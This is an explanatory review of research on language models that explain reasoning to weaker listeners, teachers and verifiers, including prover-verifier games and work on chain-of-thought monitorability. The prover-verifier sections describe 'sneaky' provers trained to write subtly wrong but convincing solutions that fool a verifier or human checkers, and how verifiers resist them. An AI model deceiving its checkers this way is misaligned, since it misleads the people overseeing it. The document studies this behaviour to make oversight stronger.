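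On six mathematics tests with no examples in the prompt, models trained this way scored an average of 2.5 points higher than models that had the same training without DeepSeek-R1's solutions as examples. The smaller model scored 56.4%, compared with 53.9%, and the larger scored 67.8%, compared with 65.3%. The gains were greatest on hard problems. However, the model served as its own listener, and some of the gain may come from practising with a stronger model's solutions in the prompt.

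Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher model only to explain. They gave it each problem and its correct solution, and rewarded explanations that raised the probability a student model of the same size gave to that solution. The reward also fell if the student would have given a step a very low probability, so the teacher couldn't succeed just by repeating the answer.

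One comparison by Cetin and colleagues comes close to a model learning from its own teaching, because the teacher and the student began as the same model. Training that model on the teacher's explanations and then on correctness gave an average of 50.5% on three tests, compared with 40.8% for training on correctness alone. When the explanations came from a copy trained to solve problems instead of to teach, the average was 43.9%, even after another model had tidied them up. Explanations written for a student were therefore better training material. But the teacher had seen the solutions and had some earlier training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also did not measure whether the teacher became better at solving problems.

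### Who gets the benefit

Most other recent work on teaching between language models is also about the benefit to the student, or to the two models working together. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to plan for a second model that carries out the plan. In the main experiment by Liu and Wu, lessons from Claude Sonnet 5 raised a DeepSeek model's success on agent tasks from 75.0% to 86.5%. Liu and Wu did not test whether writing the lessons made Claude better at the tasks. In a separate comparison, lessons the student wrote for itself raised its success by 9.7 points. Replacing them with Claude's added 1.4 points, which was one more success in 72 attempts.

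*Teach2Eval* (2025) grades teacher models by how much their weak students improve, assuming that a more capable model will help them more. That is often true, but *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) found many exceptions when it compared pairs of teachers that gave feedback to the same student over several attempts. In 29% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the task, the student did better with the teacher that was worse at solving the problems itself. A teacher also has to find the student's particular mistake and describe it in a way the student can use, and a model can be good at that without being the better problem-solver.

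## Does rewarding reasoning that a weaker model can finish make the stronger one more accurate?

Ning and colleagues scored a complete solution by how well a student did on other problems after reading it. Lee and colleagues scored the beginning of a solution by whether a smaller model could continue it to an answer that matched the answer key. The smaller model only had to finish the solution, whereas the verifier in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues had to judge it.

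### How the reward works

The writer is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the listener is the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Only the writer's weights change. It practises on about 3,000 of the harder problems in MATH and writes eight solutions to each. The training program cuts each solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the first part to the listener, which continues to an answer. Because the cut can fall almost anywhere, the writer can't learn to be clear at just one point. The solution then earns this reward:

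reward = 0.1 × own answer + 1.0 × transfer + format

"Own answer" is 1 if the writer's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and "transfer" scores the listener's answer the same way. The format part rewards a properly laid-out response, and correctness-only training also includes it. Without the format part, there are four possible rewards.

| Writer's own answer | Listener's answer | Reward |
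|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A solution with a usable beginning therefore earns ten times as much as a correct solution with an unusable one, even if its own final answer is wrong. Suppose the task is to add all the multiples of 7 below 100. One solution rewrites the sum as 7 × (1 + 2 + … + 14), then miscalculates the sum in brackets as 115 and answers 805. If the solution is cut off before this mistake, the listener can work out that the sum in brackets is 105 and reach the right answer, 735, so the solution earns 1.0. Another solution reaches 735 but uses unexplained abbreviations. If the listener misreads them and gets a different answer, the solution earns only 0.1.

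The reward for any single solution depends partly on where the solution happens to be cut. If the cut had come after the mistake, the listener would probably have repeated it, and the first solution would have earned nothing. A late cut may also leave the answer almost complete, and then the transfer reward mostly measures whether the writer was right. This overlap with the ordinary reward for correctness may be why the writer still learns to solve problems when its own answer counts for so little.

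### Results with the main pair of models

The table compares the trained models on five tests. GSM8K has school word problems, AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, and GPQA has hard science questions. The votes are over 64 attempts, except on GPQA, which uses 16.

| Test | Starting model | Correctness only | With transfer reward | Vote, correctness only | Vote, with transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
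| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| GPQA | 32.4% | 33.0% | 34.8% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

Models trained with the transfer reward scored higher on every test, but some of the gains are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain of 3.2 points is about one more problem solved per run. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the gain there is harder to attribute to the choice of questions. Lee and colleagues tested each model three times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

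Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The summary gives the gain on MATH-500 as 3.6 points for a vote over 64 attempts, but the results show a gain of 2.0 for that vote and 3.6 for a vote over 16. A separate comparison of reward weights lists the accuracy of correctness-only training as 76.8% instead of 76.2%, although the voting results are identical. If 76.8% is right, the transfer reward improved single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by only 0.2 points, or one problem in 500.

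In the same comparison, accuracy depended on the reward weights. When the writer's own answer counted for 1.0 and transfer for 0.1, accuracy was 75.8%, below correctness-only training. When both counted for 1.0, it was 77.0%. With those equal weights, a vote over 16 attempts reached 83.2%, 3 points better than with correctness-only training, but a vote over 64 reached 82.0%, no better than with correctness-only training.

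The writer also learned faster with the transfer reward, reaching 76.2% after 40 training steps, while correctness-only training took 100 steps to get there. Running the listener added only about 7% to the computation in each step, so the total was still less than half that of correctness-only training, and extra computation can't explain the improvement. But correctness-only training had already reached 74.5% after 40 steps and was improving slowly by then, so a lead of less than 2 points was enough to save 60 steps.

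### Results with other models

The experiments with Llama models went less well. The table shows the MATH-500 results for each combination of writer and listener.

| Writer | Listener | Single answer | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None (correctness only) | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | 74.0% | 82.0% |
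| Llama 8B | None (correctness only) | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 45.0% | 63.4% |

When a Llama model of similar size replaced the Qwen listener, the Qwen writer's accuracy fell to 74.0%, 2.2 points below correctness-only training. The Llama writer's accuracy fell by 5 points, although its majority-vote accuracy rose by 3.6. Both losses are larger than the gain on the same test in the main experiment.

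Llama 3B was the listener in both cases. If it often fails to finish even a good beginning, its answers are a poor measure of the writing's quality, and the writer learns from a noisier reward. It may also reason too differently from Qwen, but that can't explain why the Llama writer lost accuracy with a listener from its own family. Lee and colleagues don't test either explanation.

All the listeners were smaller than the writer, so the closest test of whether weakness helps is the comparison between the two Qwen listeners. The weaker one led to slightly more accurate single answers (by 0.6 points) but slightly less accurate voting over 64 attempts (by 1.4 points). Lee and colleagues conclude that a stronger listener tends to make voting more accurate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the benefit came from the listener's weakness. However, the differences are only three and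 seven problems.

### A denser training signal

One reason the transfer reward might help is that it gives the writer more to learn from. The training method compares the eight solutions to each problem with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are right, correctness-only training gives them equal rewards, and the writer learns nothing from the problem. Suppose the listener can finish six of the eight. With the transfer reward, those six get 1.1 and the other two get 0.1, so the average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73, so the writer learns to prefer the six. It can also learn from a problem that it gets wrong all eight times, as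 long as the listener can finish some of the attempts.

This explanation fits the faster learning. It would also mean that the listener is one way of getting a more detailed score, and that other ways might work as well. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes an alternative with no listener. A model chooses chess moves and makes claims about the position, such as how likely each side is to win, and a chess engine checks those claims. Rewarding only correct moves improved the moves but increased the error in the estimated chances of winning by up to 112%. Rewarding accurate claims as well kept the moves just as good and reduced the error by up to 30%. A similar method made the steps in mathematical reasoning more reliable. The reasoning improved without anybody having to follow it, although this method preserved the gain in accuracy rather than adding to it.

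The obvious control for the transfer reward would be to have a frozen copy of the writer finish the solutions. The reward would then be just as detailed, but the listener would start out as capable as the writer.

### Fewer private habits

Correctness-only training doesn't discourage abbreviations or leaps that only the writer can follow, as long as they lead to right answers. A listener will often fail to continue from such steps, so the transfer reward favours steps that work for other models too. These steps might also be more reliable for the writer.

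In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger and a weaker model write solutions together, flipping a coin at each word to decide which model would write it. They then used the successful solutions to train the stronger model. They compare this to dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

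West and colleagues' stronger model usually repeated its calculations inside double angle brackets, a notation that the weaker model didn't use. Within 20 updates of training with the weaker model as a partner, the share of answers with this notation fell from 99% to zero. But the stronger model's accuracy on school mathematics when working alone also fell, from 39% to 33%, while the weaker model's was 24%. The partner may not have caused this drop, because the same kind of training without a partner lowered accuracy from 40% to 34%, though it left the notation in place. West and colleagues think accuracy fell because their training discarded every failed attempt, so the model adapted to easier problems. Training on failures as well, and giving less weight to the partner's words, avoided much of the loss.

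Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a more modern version with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its partner was a frozen copy of its own starting point, so the two began equally capable and a gap opened during training. As in correctness-only training, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. They then tested each trained model alone and with the frozen copy writing every other step. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right, averaged over four mathematics tests.

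| Training | Alone | Taking turns with the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, at its best | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| Correctness only, stopped at the same step as the shared version | 53.1% | 50.6% |
| Correctness only, with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| Solutions shared with the frozen copy | 54.9% | 54.7% |

Sharing solutions made the model better at working with the frozen copy. It kept 99.8% of its solo score when the two took turns, compared with 94.3% for the model trained alone. Its reasoning was also about 9% less surprising to the copy, per word. But it was no better at solving problems by itself. It scored 1.7 points higher than the model trained alone at the same training step and 0.7 lower when each was at its best, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each score. Reaching its best score took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8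 for correctness-only training, so this experiment doesn't reproduce the savings Lee and colleagues found.

In the third row of the table, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model made the reasoning easier for the frozen copy to predict but lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Jiao and colleagues also cite research that traces part of the gain from correctness-only training to the words where the trained model departs furthest from its starting point. Some unfamiliar steps are apparently useful, so private habits may not always make reasoning worse. Sharing solutions seems to remove habits that hinder a partner without removing these useful steps, which would explain why solo accuracy neither rose nor fell.

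*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes chess programs built to team up with less skilled partners. They beat a leading type of chess engine at this team game "despite being weaker in conventional chess".

### Why voting improves more than single answers

Lee and colleagues treat majority-vote accuracy as a measure of consistency, and argue that the transfer reward makes separate attempts more likely to agree on the right answer. During training, majority-vote accuracy and the listener's success at finishing solutions tended to rise and fall together. Late in training that rewarded only correctness, both declined while the accuracy of single answers stayed level.

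But a vote can improve even if the attempts agree less. On a test with two problems, one model could always get the first right and always give the same wrong answer to the second, so its accuracy and its vote would both be 50%. Another model could get each problem right 45% of the time, with wrong answers that are all different. Its accuracy would be lower, but the right answer would be the most common one for both problems, so its vote would score 100%.

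Something like this may have happened to the Llama writer, which lost 5 points on single answers while its vote improved. The results for the Qwen writer also suggest that the transfer reward preserves variety. The starting model solved 95.2% of the problems in MATH-500 at least once in 64 attempts. Correctness-only training reduced this to 92.2%, while the model trained with the transfer reward still solved 95.0%. The transfer reward's advantage in voting therefore comes partly from avoiding a side effect of correctness-only training, which lowered the vote over 64 attempts from 82.6% to 82.2%.

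This variety helps mainly when the user can sample many answers to a question and take a vote among them, and is of little use to someone who asks the model once.

### Teachers that already have the answer

The teacher that Cetin and colleagues trained to explain known solutions also earned its reward from what a listener could do with its text. In simplified form, the reward is:

reward = how probable the solution is to the student − 3 × how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's

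The second part is the penalty for steps to which the student would give a low probability. Both parts also give a little extra weight to the least favourable word, so that one large leap still counts in a long explanation.

When the researchers removed the penalty, the teacher repeated the solution. Students trained on these texts averaged 34.1% on three tests, below their 39.2% average before any training. Students whose teacher was trained with the full reward averaged 49.5%, and those trained on edited reasoning from the far larger DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46.6%.

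Cetin and colleagues leave open whether skill at explaining known solutions carries over to finding new ones. One reason to doubt it is that a teacher that starts with the answer gets no practice searching for one or noticing when it has gone wrong.

### Learning from a weaker model's examples

A stronger model can also gain from a weaker one without explaining anything to it. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained larger models to imitate small models' written solutions to mathematics problems. Only the small models had already gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning.

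The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems. Before training, it solved 60.2% of them. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts raised this to 80.2%.

| Source of the examples | Source's own accuracy | After training on all its examples | After training only on those with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion-parameter model | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
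| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

With the best examples, the larger model achieved 94% of the gain from reinforcement learning, even though the small model it imitated was slightly worse than the larger model had been before training. The larger model probably learned a way of working through problems more than new mathematics. Yuan and colleagues found that whether the small model had learned to reason step by step mattered more than its size or accuracy.

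Using the answer key to keep only examples with right answers improved the result by 8 points for the better source and by 17 for the worse one. Without that filter, imitating the weakest model made the larger model worse.

Other kinds of help from weaker models can also do harm. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), two models that fix software bugs swapped the notes they had built up from earlier tasks. On a sample of 100 tasks, the weaker model's notes reduced the stronger model's success by 5 to 7 points, while the stronger model's notes improved the weaker one's by 1 or 2. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model finished solutions that a weaker one had begun, the reverse of the arrangement used for the transfer reward. The stronger model could be much less accurate than when it solved the same problems from scratch, even if the weaker model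 had written only a short opening. Ordinary training on whole problems made the stronger model a better solver but helped it little with these openings. Training it to continue from them raised its accuracy on this task by 2.55 points more.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, instead trained the weaker model to be a useful partner. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to take turns reasoning with a frozen copy of itself, which wrote the final answer. The researchers then replaced the copy with a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, without further training.

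The stronger model solved 96.9% of a set of mathematics problems by itself. Its accuracy fell to 93.0% with an untrained small partner and to 89.8% with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, even though that training had made the partner better at solving problems alone. With the specially trained partner, accuracy was 96.1%. On logic questions, this partner raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.8%, a gain of two questions out of 128.

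Liang and colleagues found larger gains with bigger models on visual puzzles. A partner trained this way raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a model from a different developer, by 11.5 points. Some of that gain may come from a difference in procedure. The procedure with a partner always included a request for a final answer, even when the reasoning had reached its length limit, while Kimi alone had to finish reasoning and answer within one response.

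## Does training a model to convince a weaker verifier raise or lower its accuracy?

A verifier judges whether a solution is right, unlike a listener that only finishes it, and the stronger model's reward depends on the verdict. This makes the verifier the closest thing to an overseer in experiments that train language models to explain. In the best-known of these experiments, training a model to convince a weaker verifier raised its accuracy, but left it much less accurate than training for correctness alone did.

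### Prover-verifier games

The idea comes from interactive proofs in the theory of computation, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier with far less computing power that a claim is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, so the prover's messages are useful only if the verifier can check them. For example, a verifier that can't find the factors of a large number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether the product is right.

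A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. Accepting every claim makes a verifier complete but not sound, and rejecting every claim does the reverse.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier says yes, even if the correct answer is no. Both networks therefore benefit from cooperating when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover benefits from deceiving the verifier and the verifier benefits from resisting the deception.

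In one test, each image was a grid of 100 red and blue squares with a plus sign somewhere in it, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue. It could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus when there was one, and otherwise the position of whatever looked most like one. The verifier learned to look there and to reject the lookalikes.

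Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier still accepted almost no false claims. A verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim, because its training had never required it to check anything.

The order of play also matters. Anil and colleagues prove that the game works if the verifier commits to a way of judging before it sees the problem and before the prover chooses its messages. If the prover must commit first, the verifier can adapt to the prover's strategy, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information.

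These experiments measured how often the verifier was right. They can't show whether having to convince a verifier makes a prover reason better, because the prover saw the whole image and gave no answer of its own.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models and school mathematics, where the prover has to solve the problem as well as defend the solution. They therefore defined completeness more strictly, requiring that the prover's solutions all be right and that the verifier accept them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. No real model fully achieves either, so the researchers measured how close their models came.

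The prover and the verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had used only about a thousandth as much computation in its original training. Training went in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The researchers gather right and wrong solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train a verifier to give the right solutions higher scores than the wrong ones.
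3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier. Half the time, the prompt asks for a clear and correct solution (the helpful role). The other half, it asks for a solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer (the sneaky role).
4. They add solutions from both roles to the material for training the next verifier.

The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. The prover and the verifier train on separate halves of the problems, and the researchers know the right answer to each one.

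*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example of what the helpful and sneaky provers write. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model correctly calculated the father's age, 45, in two short lines. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover also got 45, but it first restated each fact from the problem and said whose age it was about to calculate. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The rest of its reasoning was consistent with this mistake. Training the verifier on such solutions makes the same trick less likely to work again.

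In theory, checkable solutions needn't be less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover could learn to give any solution to any problem, the prover-verifier game would be stable only when it was both complete and sound, and completeness requires the prover to always be right. But a real model can't learn every solution, and its training may stop far from that stable point.

### A right answer that earns a penalty

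The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with the model's other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The calculation starts by subtracting the average score:

lead = verifier's score for this solution − average score for the batch

In the helpful role, the reward is then:

- the lead, if it is above zero and the answer is right
- minus the lead, if it is above zero and the answer is wrong
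- −1, if the lead is zero or below, whether the answer is right or wrong

In the sneaky role, the first two rules swap, so convincing wrong answers earn the most.

The following scores are invented. The four solutions average 3 points.

| Solution | Answer | Verifier's score | Lead | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in correctness-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 5 | +2 | +2 | 1 |
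| B | Wrong | 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | Right | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Solution C is right but less convincing than average. It gets the same penalty as B, which is wrong and one point more convincing than average. A wrong solution only half a point more convincing than average would lose 0.5, so it would score better than C. Training on correctness alone would reward C as much as A.

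A point on this scale is a fairly modest difference. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions, and its scores correspond to a probability that the first solution in a pair is the right one:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

A lead of one point over another solution therefore corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

This reward is one plausible source of the legibility tax. Suppose the prover finds an unusual but correct way to solve a hard problem, and the small verifier can't follow it. Training then makes that solution less likely, even though it may be the only kind that gets the problem right. Penalising less convincing solutions does have the advantage of letting the reward rank solutions that are equally correct. The transfer reward can also rank them, but accuracy rose slightly in its main experiment, so a more detailed reward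 doesn't have to lower accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because it made the game work better. They also tried a reward that put correctness first. In the helpful role, a right solution earned the verifier's score and a wrong one earned −2, which was below practically any score the verifier gave. With the four solutions above, A would earn 5, C would earn 2, and B and D would each earn −2, so both right solutions would earn more than the wrong ones.

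With this reward, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise sneaky solutions without checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. With the reward that put correctness first, the small model could do this easily throughout training. With the original reward, it could do so easily at the end of the first round but was close to guessing by the last. Putting correctness first may therefore reduce the tax but make the verifier less useful. The researchers caution that they may not have found the best settings for this reward, and they didn't test the resulting solutions on people.

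### More accurate than what?

The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds but stayed well below that of a model trained only for correctness. In Kim and Lee's summary, the prover reached about 60% and the correctness-only model about 80%. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the improvement that correctness-only training did. Together, these rounded figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

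The game therefore raised accuracy above the starting model's but left it 20 points below the stronger baseline's. The comparison with the stronger baseline is the one that matters for the claim that explaining to a weaker overseer improves reasoning.

Some of the rise in the prover's accuracy from one round to the next could come from longer training rather than a better verifier. The researchers deliberately change only the verifier's training material between rounds, and the prover restarts from its original weights, so it doesn't carry over what it learned earlier. But in the main experiment, a round ended when the sneaky solutions became as convincing as the helpful ones, which took longer as the verifier improved and so gave later provers more practice.

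The requirement to be clear also doesn't account for all of the 20 points lost. The prover spent half its training in the sneaky role, where the reward favoured wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, and suggest this may be because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. A model trained only to be clear and correct might have lost less.

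Solution length may also affect accuracy. Correctness-only training led the model to write longer solutions that solved the same problem in several ways, which gave it more computation for each answer and perhaps a chance to compare results. The helpful prover wrote coherent solutions throughout training. If the verifier discouraged repeated attempts, the helpful prover would have lost this extra computation, which could lower its accuracy even if it did not have to simplify its reasoning. A fairer comparison would let both models write the same amount of text and train the helpful prover without a sneaky role, against a verifier that was already hard to fool.

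### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the game made solutions easier for people to check, which was its purpose. They gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from different stages of training and wasn't told which judgements were right. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

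As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. As with the model's own accuracy, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. By the end, the solutions were only as easy to judge as the starting model's, though the prover solved far more problems. The benefit is clearer compared with correctness-only training, which made solutions harder to judge.

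The test left out problems for which the researchers had only right or only wrong solutions, which were about a third of the problems in each round. The results therefore apply mainly to problems that the prover sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. With more time, the contractors could probably have solved many of these problems themselves, so the test is weaker evidence about an overseer who couldn't solve them at all.

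In an earlier pilot with ten people, the sneaky prover's solutions became harder to judge over the rounds. Participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. But if the result holds, the same training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model better at hiding mistakes from people.

### How weak should the verifier be?

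Kirchner and colleagues repeated the game with verifiers of different sizes, measured by their pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's share of the prover's computation | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, a weak prover and solutions that were hard to follow |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | Stable training, with much the same pattern across sizes |
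| Equal | An accurate prover, but solutions that were hard to follow |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's solutions could turn into nonsense. When asked the age of Shawna's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would define "some useful notations", switched to dollar amounts, and concluded that someone had paid $385. A verifier this weak may be unable to tell a real solution from text that resembles one, in which case training gives the prover little incentive to write real solutions.

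The equal-sized verifier failed differently. It didn't become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with newly trained sneaky provers that didn't share weights with a helpful prover. None of these attacks succeeded after the first round of the game against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, but two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size.

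These results are relevant to the capability gap because they include a verifier as strong as the prover. They suggest that a moderately weaker verifier makes solutions clearer, but not that its weakness makes the prover more accurate. The prover did well with an equal-sized verifier, and when the verifier's approval was the whole reward, larger verifiers led to higher peak accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues caution that unsuitable settings may have caused the failures at the extremes. They tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training only for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, then used the same mix for the other verifiers. The useful range might be wider than it appears, or different for harder problems. Still, they suspect that the failures also have causes other than the settings, and the two they propose would apply to other pairs of models.

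### Separating the solver from the translator

In the original game, the prover does its reasoning in the same text that the verifier reads. If it needs a messy calculation to find the answer, it has to either show that calculation to the verifier or do without it. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the legibility tax may therefore be too high. They propose training one model to find the right answer and a second to rewrite the first model's reasoning so that people can check it.

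Kim and Lee built a version of this. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze its weights. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a clear solution with the same answer. The translator plays the game with a verifier, and a sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers.

They also redefined completeness so that the verifier must accept the translated solution whenever its answer is right, but the answer doesn't always have to be right. A model can then be fully checkable and still make mistakes, as long as the verifier recognises them. This is closer to what an overseer needs, because no useful model is right about everything.

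The solver and translators were versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver with correctness-only training | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about one problem. The ordinary game fell almost 35 points short of correctness-only training. It achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that correctness-only training did, compared with half in the original experiment.

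That makes the ordinary game look worse than it did in OpenAI's experiments, and the implementation may be partly responsible. Kim and Lee used much weaker models, a different reinforcement learning method and different prompts, and they told the sneaky prover the right answer. They stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer write solutions as convincing as the helpful one's, while the translator had eight rounds. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about other models, although its direction agrees with the earlier result.

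Kim and Lee also point out that their ordinary prover could not reason before it began its proof, whereas the translator started from a worked solution. They suggest that this could be another main cause of the lost accuracy, alongside rewarding one model for both correctness and clarity. A prover that reasoned privately before writing for the verifier might recover much of that accuracy without a second model. Reasoning models could do this if the game judged only their final response.

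The experiment didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check, and one published example gives reason for doubt. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The final translator's honest solution works out that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the last step of adding 42 and 126. The sneaky translator's solution has the same working and differs mainly in its final answer, 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to notice that the answer should be the total for both days and do the addition.

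The translator could leave out the step because its prompt contained the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which doesn't require the same reasoning. An overseer who reads the translation is checking a new argument for the solver's answer, and learns little about how the solver reached it. That may be enough in mathematics, where a valid proof establishes the answer whoever wrote it. It would be less useful to an overseer who wants to know why a model took an action.

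The verifier also may not have been weaker than the solver at mathematics. It was smaller but came from a newer family of models. Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters and found little improvement in clarity.

Freezing the solver protects it from the legibility tax because nothing in the game can change its weights or its answers. For the same reason, the solver can't gain anything from the explaining. A perfectly faithful translator is exactly as accurate as the solver, since it repeats the solver's wrong answers in clearer prose. In the opening example with five invented conditions, this design would remove the accuracy lost to clarity, but it would also remove any gain from explaining at all or from having a weaker listener, leaving only the gain from catching errors.

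The solver could benefit if it tried again after the verifier rejected a translation, or if its own training rewarded solutions that translate well. Any gain from trying again would come from the verifier's judgement, not from the explaining. Rewarding solutions that translate well would come closer to improving a model by making it explain itself, but it would also bring back the pressure on the solver's reasoning that separating it from the translator was meant to remove.

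### Adding clarity to a reward for correctness

Other researchers have kept the reward for right answers and added a second reward for clear reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic, mathematics and algorithm puzzles. They removed the final answer from the model's reasoning and had GPT-4o mini work out the answer from the rest, once with the original question and once without it. The model earned an extra point if the two answers matched, since its reasoning then presumably contained all the information needed.

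| Answer | Reasoning sufficient by itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 2 |
| Right | No | 1 |
| Wrong | Yes | 1 |
| Wrong | No | 0 |

With this reward, a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one, whereas in the game by Kirchner and colleagues it could do better. Yu and colleagues found that the extra reward made the reasoning more complete, while accuracy stayed about the same as with correctness-only training. Correctness-only training seemed slightly ahead at the end of one run, but further experiments suggested that the difference wasn't reliable.

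This suggests that a legibility tax isn't inevitable and may depend on how much correctness the reward lets the model give up for clarity. But the test was also easier to pass, because GPT-4o mini didn't have to decide whether the reasoning was right and no sneaky model was trained to deceive it. Yu and colleagues also wanted a verifier strong enough to follow sophisticated reasoning, so their experiment isn't evidence about writing for a weaker one.

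The extra reward didn't raise accuracy either. It brought no reliable improvement on puzzles that the starting model almost never solved. Yu and colleagues explain that a reward for clear reasoning adds no information about how to solve the task.

Training a Qwen model to imitate teaching-style reasoning before reinforcement learning did raise its accuracy. The examples came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which wrote out its reasoning for eight kinds of puzzle as if it were teaching a student. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, Qwen's accuracy was between about 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any. Its reasoning also became more complete. However, o3-mini is a different and more capable model, so the benefit went to the model that learned from the explanations rather than the one that wrote them. The comparison also can't separate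 the effect of the teaching style from that of imitating o3-mini.

Training can make a chain of thought clearer without a verifier. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of thought if it makes the model's own output more probable than the model's other chains of thought for the same problem do. They applied this to a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B whose reasoning had become less informative after training to keep it short. On science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost quality, as rated by another model for completeness and readability, and kept 80% of the savings in length. Performance on a general knowledge test and a mathematics competition stayed level or improved. The reward didn't involve a verifier, so any improvement can't come from adapting to a weaker one.

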